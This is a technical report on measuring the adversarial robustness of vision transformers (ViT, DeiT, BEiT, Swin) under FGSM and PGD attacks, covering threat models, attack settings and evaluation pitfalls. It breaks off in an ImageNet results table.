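# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers (ViT, DeiT, BEiT, Swin) under FGSM and PGD attacks

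## Vision transformers and the attacks used to test them

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into patches and relating them to one another through an operation called attention. The transformer design comes from machine translation, and researchers at Google introduced the standard version for images, ViT, in 2020. Until then, almost every strong image classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. Researchers still usually compare vision transformers with CNNs such as ResNet.

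Both kinds of network often misclassify images that someone who knows the network has altered, even when the change is hard to see. An image altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify such images correctly. Researchers measure it by attacking their own models and counting how many images the models still classify correctly.

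Most of these measurements use one of two public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels, in ten classes. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, and papers report accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, usually cropped to 224×224 pixels. Researchers use ImageNet-21k, a superset with about 14 million images, for pre-training; some papers call it ImageNet-22K.

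### From pixels to a class label

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) kept ViT as close as they could to the transformers then used for text, with image patches in place of words. The model ViT-B/16, where B stands for the base size and 16 for the patch width in pixels, splits a 224×224-pixel colour image into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 numbers, and a trained matrix E maps them to a vector of length D, the patch's embedding. In the base model, D is also 768.

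The model then puts one more vector at the front of the sequence, the class token. It is the same trained vector for every image, so at this point it holds nothing about the picture. Attention takes no account of the order of its inputs, so the model also adds a trained position embedding to each of the 197 vectors:

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; …; x₁₉₆E] + E_pos

These vectors, or tokens, pass through 12 blocks of the same form. Each block has an attention layer and a small two-layer network, the MLP. In the attention layer, trained matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and d the length of a query, the layer computes

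Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Row i of QKᵀ contains the dot products of token i's query with every key in the image. Dividing by √d keeps these products from growing with the vectors' dimension d, and the softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. Each block of ViT-B runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has d = 64, and another matrix combines their outputs.

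In ViT, self-attention lets any patch influence any other from the first block on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues examined the attention weights and found that some heads in the lowest layers already attend to most of the image, while others attend mainly to nearby patches.

The MLP treats each token separately. It widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth nonlinear function (GELU) and narrows the result back to 768. Layer normalisation (LN), which rescales each token, comes before both parts of the block, and a residual connection adds each part's input to its output. With MSA for the multi-head attention layer, one block computes

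z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

After the last block, a linear classifier computes one score per class from the class token alone. The patch tokens affect these scores only through the information that attention has moved into the class token.

Each layer of a CNN is built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. ViT has few such assumptions built in beyond dividing the image into patches, so it must learn the rest from data. It also needs enough patches to relate to one another. A CIFAR-10 image yields only four 16×16 patches, so researchers either use smaller patches or enlarge the image first.

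### What DeiT, BEiT and Swin change

DeiT is ViT with a different training procedure. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) kept the ViT-B architecture and trained it on ImageNet alone. ViT-B/16, also trained only on ImageNet, had reached 77.9% clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) with 384×384-pixel inputs. DeiT-B reached 81.8% at 224×224, and 83.1% after further training at 384×384.

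Much of the new recipe is data augmentation: random distortions of the image (RandAugment), blends of two images and their labels (Mixup), rectangles pasted from one image into another (CutMix) and random erasing. Touvron and colleagues also softened the labels slightly, replaced dropout with randomly skipping layers during training, and cut the weight decay from 0.3 to 0.05. Because of such choices, two networks with the same architecture can be quite different classifiers. When Touvron and colleagues replaced the AdamW optimiser with plain stochastic gradient descent, accuracy fell to 74.5%, and the changes they tried to the augmentation lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

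Touvron and colleagues also offer a distilled DeiT, which learns partly from another network. It has one extra token, the distillation token, with its own linear classifier. The class token trains towards the true label y, and the distillation token towards y_t, the class that a teacher network picks for the same image. In its basic form, with a single set of class scores Z, the loss is

½ CE(softmax(Z), y) + ½ CE(softmax(Z), y_t)

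where CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. At test time the model adds the two classifiers' probabilities, so an attack on it should differentiate that sum. The default teacher is a CNN, a RegNetY with 84 million parameters, and some of its habits carry over. The undistilled DeiT-B disagreed with a RegNetY on 13.3% of images, the distilled one on 10.2%. A distilled DeiT is an awkward representative of "transformers" in any comparison with CNNs.

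BEiT changes what the network does before it meets a label. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, took the ViT-B encoder and pre-trained it to fill in missing parts of images. A separate network, the tokenizer from OpenAI's DALL-E, first converts each image into a 14×14 grid of visual tokens, each one an entry in a vocabulary of 8,192. BEiT then receives the image with about 40% of its patches masked out in blocks, and must predict the visual token at every masked position. In training it maximises

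Σ_{i masked} log p(zᵢ | masked image)

where zᵢ is the visual token of the original patch i. Bao and colleagues ran this for 800 passes over ImageNet without using the labels, then attached a linear classifier to the average of the patch vectors and fine-tuned the whole network with labels, mostly under DeiT's settings. The base model reached 83.2%.

Bao and colleagues train the network to predict tokens rather than pixels because, they argue, predicting pixels makes it spend its capacity on short-range detail and high frequencies. In a shorter run of 300 epochs, predicting tokens gave 82.86% clean accuracy, compared with 81.04% for pixels. This result supports their choice but doesn't show whether the resulting features are harder to attack. The tokenizer's discrete output doesn't hinder an attacker, since it is used only as a pre-training target and not in classification.

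According to *Teaching Matters* (2022), BEiT's developers released checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) from both before and after fine-tuning with ImageNet labels, and only the fine-tuned ones are ImageNet classifiers. Bao and colleagues describe a variant, BEiT+, that adds trained scaling factors on each layer's output (LayerScale) and an attention bias that depends on the relative position of two patches.

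Of the four models, only Swin (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *Swin Transformer*) has a substantially different architecture. It splits a 224×224 image into patches of 4×4 pixels, which gives 56×56 = 3,136 tokens. Global attention would compare about 9.8 million pairs of tokens, so Swin divides the grid into windows of 7×7 tokens and computes attention only inside each window, which leaves about 154,000 pairs. The next block shifts the windows three tokens down and three across, so that tokens on either side of an old border share a window. Without the shift, the smallest Swin lost 1.1 points of clean accuracy.

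Between stages, Swin merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring tokens into one, and the grid shrinks from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7. In the last stage a single window covers the whole grid, so attention is global there after all. This hierarchy resembles that of a CNN. Swin has no class token and classifies from the average of its final tokens. Its attention formula has one extra term, a trained matrix B that depends on the relative position of two tokens:

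Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + B) V

Liu and colleagues took most of their training recipe from DeiT. Swin-B reached 83.5% on ImageNet against DeiT-B's 81.8%, at about the same size.

| Model | Architecture, compared with ViT-B/16 | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Global attention, class token | Labelled images, often ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet |
| DeiT | Identical | ImageNet only, heavy augmentation |
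| DeiT, distilled | One extra token and classifier | As DeiT, plus labels from a CNN teacher |
| BEiT | Same encoder, average of patches instead of class token; BEiT+ adds LayerScale and relative position bias | Prediction of masked patches, then labels |
| Swin | 4×4 patches, shifted windows, four stages, relative position bias, no class token | Mostly DeiT's recipe |

In principle, then, comparing DeiT with Swin mostly tests architecture, and comparing DeiT with BEiT mostly tests pre-training, while comparing ViT with Swin isolates neither. Differences between public checkpoints make the results harder to interpret. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) evaluated models as their designers had released them. The ViTs had been trained on ImageNet-21k, but the DeiT and Swin models had not. Models with the same size label also differed in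 size. The ViT-S/16 had eight layers and 49 million parameters, while the DeiT-S/16 had twelve layers and 22 million.

### The ℓ∞ threat model and robust accuracy

An attack needs a limit, or the attacker could simply swap in a different picture. The ℓ∞ threat model lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than a perturbation budget ε. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and i runs over all the colour values, the rule is

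‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

The altered values must also stay within the valid range of 0 to 1. This report writes budgets as fractions of 255, the number of steps from black to full brightness in an ordinary image file, so ε = 4/255 allows each value to change by up to four steps. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 4.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue for measuring change with the ℓ∞ norm because an 8-bit image already discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to differences below that precision. Larger budgets need a different justification, which is that the image still looks the same. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) use the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity and leave richer notions to later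 work. The limit is only a rough measure of similarity, since shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes nothing a viewer would care about but can exceed the budget at every sharp edge. Mądry and colleagues also point out that an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image uniformly grey.

The effect of the budget also depends on whether it applies before or after the image is resized. If a model enlarges CIFAR-10 images to 224×224, an attacker might control the 3,072 values of the small image or the 150,528 values of the large one. Controlling the large image gives the attacker far more freedom at the same ε.

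The attacks in this setting are white-box: the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the gradients. They are also untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success. Robust accuracy is then the share of n test images that the model f still classifies correctly after the attack:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ′) = yⱼ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Images that the model misclassified from the start count as failures too. One would like to know the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error, but an attack tries only some of the permitted changes. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one. It can be far too high under gradient masking, a condition in which the gradients mislead the attack, and for that reason many papers add AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of four attacks.

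### FGSM: one step along the gradient's sign

Every operation between the pixels and the class scores of these models is differentiable, so the backpropagation that computes gradients for the weights during training can also compute them for the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) requires only the pixel gradients.

Let L(θ, x, y) be the cross-entropy loss of a model with weights θ, which for a single label is −log of the probability that the model assigns to the true class y. The attacker holds θ fixed and looks for a change δ to the image that raises the loss. Write g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) for the gradient with respect to the pixels. For small δ,

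L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum and has its own limit, |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ goes to its limit in the direction of gᵢ, so δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), and the loss rises by about ε Σᵢ|gᵢ|. The attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

followed by clipping to the range from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in this form, and it costs one forward and one backward pass through the model.

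A purely linear model shows why such small changes can do so much. Suppose a model computes a score w·x and predicts the right class when the score is positive. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001. If the attacker moves every input by ε = 1/255 against the sign of its weight, the score falls by

ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = (1/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 0.59

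An image with a score of 0.5 ends up at −0.09, on the wrong side of zero, though no value has moved by more than one grey level. The score shifts by 0.59 because very many tiny changes all push it in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights have magnitude 0.001 and each input moves up or down by one grey level at random, the typical shift is about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller.

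Larger images are not necessarily easier to attack. With the same weights, the model's output for a CIFAR-10 image would shift by only 0.012, but a model with fewer inputs usually has larger weights on each.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the exact worst permitted change, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that this also holds for logistic regression. It does not hold for a transformer, where the attention weights and GELU outputs change with the pixels, making the gradient at x a less reliable guide to the loss farther from x. Because FGSM still takes the full distance ε in one step, it will move some pixels the wrong way when the sign of their gradient flips along the route. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was designed to be fast, not optimal, so high accuracy under FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness.

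### PGD: many smaller steps

The obvious repair is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with steps of one grey level and named it the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, adds a random starting point:

x⁰ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε]

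xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the permitted range. Under the ℓ∞ rule, the projection clips each value separately to the interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). For example, if a pixel starts at 100 grey levels and the budget is 4, its permitted range is 96 to 104. If the attack has reached 103 and the next step is +2, the projection brings 105 back to 104. The interval is always computed from the original value xᵢ. If an implementation clips around the previous step's value instead, the total change can exceed ε, and the results no longer correspond to the stated budget.

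PGD-n takes n such steps, which requires n forward and backward passes for each start. FGSM is PGD with one step of size α = ε from the unmodified image. Code does not always use these names consistently. For example, the library documented in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as PGD under the ℓ∞ limit with no random start.

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD's starting point had little effect on the loss it reached. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the end points lay far apart but had similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find images with much higher loss than PGD does. The results are decent evidence for this conjecture on the networks they studied, which were CNNs on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For a vision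 transformer on ImageNet, the conjecture is an assumption that an evaluator has to check.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Standard training looks for weights that make the loss small on ordinary images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst images an attacker could produce. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

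where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. In practice each update has two parts: PGD runs against the current weights to produce adversarial versions of a batch of images, and the optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those. The examples must be fresh each time, because a change that fooled the model an hour ago may no longer fool it. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with FGSM, giving equal weight to the clean and the adversarial loss.

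The worst δ depends on θ, but Danskin's theorem shows when the two parts can still be combined. If the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at an exact inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Mądry and colleagues concede that neither condition holds in their experiments, because ReLU units and max-pooling are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. They rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Transformers built from GELU, softmax and layer normalisation are smooth, so they meet the first condition, but PGD still finds only approximate maxima. A small loss under PGD therefore shows only that PGD found no permitted change that fools the model on an image, whereas a small true inner maximum would guarantee that no such change exists.

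Adversarial training also takes much more computation than standard training. With seven PGD steps, the number Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each update takes eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

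## Choosing the perturbation budget and the attack settings

A robust accuracy of 45% could be excellent or poor, depending on the perturbation budget, the attack and the images used. Most mistakes in these settings weaken the attack, which makes the model look more robust than it is. They are easy to miss because the code doesn't crash and the results look good.

### The budget and its units

Many papers give ε as a decimal, and multiplying it by 255 converts it to grey levels.

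| ε as a decimal | ε in 255ths | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.255/255 | Models with standard training |
| 0.0039 | 1/255 | Models with standard training |
| 0.01 | 2.55/255 | Upper end for such models |
| 0.0157 | 4/255 | Defended models on ImageNet |
| 0.03 | 7.65/255 | Rounded form of the next row |
| 0.0314 | 8/255 | Defended models on CIFAR-10 |

Testing at 0.03 instead of 8/255 can raise measured accuracy enough to be mistaken for a small improvement in robustness. The adversarially trained wide ResNet that Mądry and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.3% clean accuracy to 45.8% under PGD-20 at 8/255, an average of 5.2 points per grey level. At that rate, testing at 0.03 would add about 1.8 points.

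Some papers give ε without a unit. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) lists FGSM and PGD attacks at ε = 0.25 and ε = 1. These values are presumably in grey levels, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 1 would let the attacker replace the image with any other.

### Small budgets for undefended models, larger ones for defended models

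A budget can show a difference in robustness between two models only if at least one of them still classifies some images correctly. For models with standard training, that requires a very small ε. Shao and colleagues used budgets from 0.001 to 0.01, and nearly every model was close to 0% accuracy at 0.01. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) report in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* that earlier studies with strong attacks found 0% accuracy for both undefended ViTs and undefended ResNets at 4/255. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) used a budget of one grey level in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*.

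*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) set ε separately for each model so that the best attack left roughly 50% accuracy. The aim was to compare attacks, and differences between attacks shrink when accuracy is near zero or near its clean value. Differences between models shrink in the same way, but comparing models requires a shared ε.

If the attacker saves the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file, rounding removes any change smaller than half a grey level. Results at a budget of 0.001 therefore measure how sensitive the network is to its numerical input, and an attacker who can only submit image files could not reproduce them.

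For defended models, *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) instead sets the budget at the smallest value that pushes an undefended model below 1% accuracy. In one of the paper's two ℓ∞ settings, that value was 0.024, or 6.12/255. Any accuracy a defended model keeps at that budget is due to the defence. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 nearly meets the same criterion. Under PGD-20, Mądry and colleagues' wide network kept only 3.5% accuracy after standard training, compared with 45.8% after adversarial training.

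On ImageNet, 4/255 also reduces undefended models' accuracy to zero, and Debenedetti and colleagues call it the most studied budget there. A smaller budget than on CIFAR-10 makes sense because the attacker controls 49 times as many values and the model must distinguish 1,000 classes. Both budgets are otherwise conventions, and neither marks the point where people start to notice a change. The main reason to use them now is to make results comparable. Public leaderboards such as *RobustBench* (2020) run AutoAttack at fixed budgets, so a model tested only at some other ε can't be ranked.

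*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10 but 0.062 on ImageNet for its attacks on pairs of models. The ImageNet budget is 15.8/255, almost four times the usual one.

### Normalisation: which numbers the budget applies to

Few networks take pixels in [0, 1] directly. Preprocessing usually subtracts a mean m and divides by a scale s:

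u = (x − m) / s

A change of δ in the pixel x changes the network's input u by δ/s. If the attack code applies its budget ε to u instead of x, the attacker can change each pixel by at most sε. For inputs scaled to [−1, 1], s is 0.5, so a budget of 8/255 applied to u allows a change of only 4/255 in x.

The error is larger for the many ImageNet models that divide the colour channels by their standard deviations, which are about 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A nominal 8/255 applied after this normalisation is only about 1.8/255 in pixel space. The mistake is especially harmful in comparisons, because checkpoints use different scalings. At a nominal 4/255, the perturbation would be 2/255 for a model with inputs in [−1, 1] but about 0.9/255 for a model scaled by standard deviations, and the second model would look more robust only because the attack on it was weaker.

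The usual sanity checks don't detect a budget applied to normalized images instead of pixels. The step size shrinks by the same factor as the budget, so PGD still lowers accuracy more than FGSM, and accuracy still falls as ε grows. The reliable check is to convert the altered images back to pixels, subtract the originals and multiply the largest absolute difference by 255. FGSM at 8/255 should give 8, because it moves almost every pixel by the full budget.

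Normalisation can also cause a clipping error, which has the opposite effect. If the inputs run from −1 to 1 and the code still clips them to [0, 1], every pixel darker than mid-grey becomes mid-grey. Running the attack with ε = 0 reveals this error, because accuracy should then equal clean accuracy exactly. The simplest way to avoid both errors is to make normalisation the first layer of the model and run the attack on pixels in [0, 1]. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also uses this domain.

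### Resizing: how many numbers the attacker controls

Attacking a CIFAR-10 image after enlarging it from 32×32 to 224×224, rather than before, gives the attacker 49 times as many values to change. Bilinear enlargement computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If an attacker changes each pixel of the small image by at most ε, no pixel of the large image changes by more than ε. With the same ε, an attacker who acts after resizing can therefore produce every large image that one who acts before it can, as well as others.

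The linear approximation behind FGSM gives a rough idea of how much more. Suppose the enlargement simply repeats each pixel in a 7×7 block, and let g_k be the loss gradient at pixel k of the large image. The two attacks raise the loss by about

after resizing: ε Σ_k |g_k|

before resizing: ε Σ_blocks |Σ_{k in block} g_k|

If the 49 gradients in a block all have the same sign, the two attacks are equally strong. If the gradients are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about √49 = 7 times the size of a single gradient instead of 49 times. The attack on the large image is then about seven times as strong at the same ε. Real gradients probably fall between these two cases.

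This error makes a model look worse than it is by CIFAR-10's usual standard. In their adversarial training experiment, Shao and colleagues avoided it by keeping the images at 32×32 and shrinking ViT-B/16's patches to 4×4 pixels, which gives 64 patches. They did this expressly to keep the attack radius comparable. Debenedetti and colleagues also adapted the network to the small images. In XCiT, a variant of the vision transformer, they changed the stride of the convolutions that form the patches from two to one. If a checkpoint needs large inputs, the evaluator can put the resizing inside the model, before normalisation, and compute the gradient through it. The perturbed image's dimensions show whether the code attacked the original or the resized image.

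On ImageNet, researchers usually crop images to 224×224 before attacking them. A 384×384 input has 2.9 times as many values for the attacker to change, so any table should list the input resolution next to ε.

### Step size and number of steps

How far a PGD attack can move an input depends on its reach, the number of steps n times the step size α, so the step count in a name like PGD-20 isn't enough to determine it. Published settings differ widely in reach. On CIFAR-10, for example, the PGD attack in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) takes 40 steps of 0.003 at ε = 0.03.

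| Setting | ε | Steps × step size | Reach / ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues, undefended models | 1/255 | 8 × 0.125/255 | 1.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, training | 8/255 | 7 × 2/255 | 1.75 |
| PGD-5 in adversarial training on ImageNet | 4/255 | 5 × 2/255 | 2.5 |
| *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* | 0.03 | 40 × 0.003 | 4.0 |
| PGD-20 with steps of 0.007 | 0.03 | 20 × 0.007 | 4.7 |
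| Mądry and colleagues, hardest test | 8/255 | 20 × 2/255 | 5.0 |

A reach (step size times number of steps) equal to ε leaves no margin. Starting from the clean image, a pixel gets to the edge of its permitted range only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With eight steps, a single step in the opposite direction leaves the pixel at 0.75ε, because it also cancels one of the other seven. With a random start, a pixel can begin anywhere from 0 to 2ε away from the edge in the direction that increases the loss, so a reach of ε is enough for only half the pixels, even if no gradient changes sign. Covering every pixel requires a reach of at least 2ε.

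PGD can work even when its steps add up to less than ε, because the most damaging change to some pixels is smaller than ε. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments, PGD still did more damage than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that ten-step PGD was weaker than FGSM, but on tabular network-security data rather than images. Of the five step sizes tested, the conventional one, the largest budget divided by the number of steps, produced the weakest attack. The paper nevertheless recommends dividing each budget by the number of steps, which would make the steps add up to exactly ε, and evaluators of image models should not copy that recommendation.

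Steps can also be too large. With α = 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel to one of its two limits, so the attack can't refine the perturbation. Between these extremes the choice matters less. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared steps from ε down to ε/75 over 150 iterations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found ε/10 best on average. Croce and Hein tried ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 defended models. The lowest robust accuracy came most often from ε/4 with momentum, where each step keeps part of the previous direction. According to *Robust Feature Inference* (2023), several works on RobustBench also use ε/4, and the other common choice is 2ε divided by the number of steps.

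All of these rules tie α to ε. Code that keeps α fixed while ε varies will fail at large budgets because the steps are too small to use the full budget. For example, five steps of 2/255 cover at most 10/255, which is 2.5ε when ε = 4/255 but only about 0.6ε when ε = 16/255.

To check whether an attack uses enough steps, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number and confirming that the attack does not succeed more often. In Mądry and colleagues' results, robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, so stopping at seven steps would have overstated the model's robustness by at least 4.2 points. For the adversarially trained XCiT-S12 and a ResNet-50, Debenedetti and colleagues needed at least 100 steps to reach the highest loss on the images they examined, though most of the increase came in the first few. However, a large number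 of steps does not guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss often levels off early, below what a better schedule reaches, and further steps do not raise it.

### Restarts and the loss

With several random starts, an image counts as a failure if the attack succeeds from any of them, so adding starts can only lower robust accuracy. On MNIST, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 lowered robust accuracy under Mądry and colleagues' 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reports that at least ten starting points have been effective in earlier work. Ten starts take ten times as much computation as one if each is run on every image, so it makes sense to run later starts only on images for which the earlier ones failed.

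The same rule applies to combining different attacks, which means taking each image's worst outcome across all the attacks before averaging over images. Averaging each attack separately and reporting only the most successful one misses every image that only a different attack can break.

The choice of loss is easy to overlook because the cross-entropy is the default almost everywhere. With class scores z and probabilities p, its gradient for the true class y is

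∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓz_i

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and all the other p_i are close to 0, so both terms nearly vanish. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the gradient can then become exactly zero. Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work far better without changing any of the model's predictions.

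A margin loss avoids the saturation by using the scores directly:

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin used in the CW loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Croce and Hein's DLR loss divides this margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect. Across their 43 models, average robust accuracy under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to either of the other losses therefore lowered accuracy by more than four points. Replacing the fixed step with their adaptive schedule, which starts at 2ε and halves the step when progress stalls, lowered it by less than one point under cross-entropy. An evaluator with time for only one extra run should probably use it to try a second loss.

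### How many images

Attacks are expensive, and many studies use a subset of the test images. Let p be the share of all such images that the model would classify correctly under the attack. Each randomly drawn image then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1 − p). The average over n independent images has standard error √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is approximately

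± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 points for the 1,000 images used by Bhojanapalli et al. and Shao et al., ±1.4 for the 5,000 ImageNet images in RobustBench's subset, and ±1.0 for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The normal approximation behind these margins is unreliable near zero. If a model gets none of 1,000 images right, its true robust accuracy could still be as high as about 0.3% at the same confidence level.

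For two models tested on different sets of 1,000 images, the uncertainty of the difference is ±4.4 points. Testing both on the same images is usually much better. Let b be the number of images that only the first model gets right and c the number that only the second does. The difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 1,000, b = 80 and c = 50, the first model leads by 3.0 ± 2.2 points, so its lead is probably real. The interval accounts only for random sampling of the images, not for a weak attack or variation between training runs of the same model.

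The formula also assumes that the images are chosen at random. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so if the files are in class order, the first 1,000 cover only 20 of the 1,000 classes. Clean and robust accuracy should be measured on the same images. Shao and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole set and robust accuracy on 1,000 images, which adds some noise to the gap between the two.

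### A protocol and the curve it should produce

The following steps come mainly from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which warns against following its checklist blindly. The numbers are reasonable defaults for ℓ∞ attacks on these models.

1. Put resizing and normalisation inside the model and switch it to evaluation mode, so that layers skipped at random during training stay on. Confirm that an attack with ε = 0 returns the clean accuracy.
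2. Use all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or at least 5,000 ImageNet images drawn at random across classes. Give every model the same ones.
3. Choose a range of budgets. For undefended models, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 (all over 255) cover the fall. For defended models, use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which include both customary values.
4. At each budget run FGSM, then PGD-50 with a random start and α = ε/10, which reaches 5ε. Measure the largest pixel change.
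5. At the customary budget, double the steps until robust accuracy stops falling. Then add ten random starts and a margin loss, and count an image as a failure if any run breaks it.
6. Run AutoAttack at the same budget, and test for gradient masking if it finds many failures that PGD missed.
7. Report ε in pixels, the input resolution, α, n, the number of starts, the loss, the number of images and the 95% interval.

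Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy, never rises and ends at zero. Testing at one fixed ε can't show this curve, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats the warning that it can mistake a failed attack for a robust model. Debenedetti and colleagues plotted the curve for an XCiT-S12 trained at 4/255, whose accuracy under AutoAttack fell steadily to about 0% at 16/255. An undefended model's curve has the same shape but drops to zero within the first few grey levels.

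Departures from this shape point to particular faults. If accuracy rises with ε, the attack is failing at the larger budget, because every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one. A curve that flattens well above zero often comes from a step size that didn't grow with ε. Budgets above 0.5 allow a uniformly grey image, so accuracy above chance there also means the attack is failing. The normalisation error only stretches the curve sideways, by a factor of two for inputs in [−1, 1], so step 4 includes a direct measurement of the pixel change.

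The curve can also come from searching for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does. Halving the interval from 0 to 16/255 seven times locates this value to within an eighth of a grey level. Sorting the images by this value then gives robust accuracy at every budget in the range. Two models can be compared over the whole range, and if their curves cross, which one is more robust depends on the budget.

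## Measuring models trained without a defence

Models with standard training have almost no accuracy left at the perturbation budgets normally used to test defended models, so differences between ViT, DeiT, BEiT and Swin show only at much smaller budgets, mostly below 1.5 grey levels. Most of the measurements date from 2021 and 2022, so they describe the checkpoints of those years rather than current models.

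### How accuracy falls on ImageNet

Shao and colleagues published the widest comparison in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They ran 40-step PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01. The table gives some of their results in per cent, with ε converted to units of 1/255. Every ViT and DeiT in the table uses 16×16 patches.

| Model | Clean | 0.255/255 | 0.765/255 | 1.275/255 | 2.55/255 |
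|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 77.6 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| ViT-B | 75.7 | 48.9 | 14.6 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| ViT-L | 79.2 | 55.1 | 23.4 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| DeiT-T | 72.3 | 36.8 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| DeiT-S | 77.7 | 48.9 | 17.6 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| DeiT-B | 81.3 | 46.6 | 14.3 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 81.8 | 55.6 | 17.7 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
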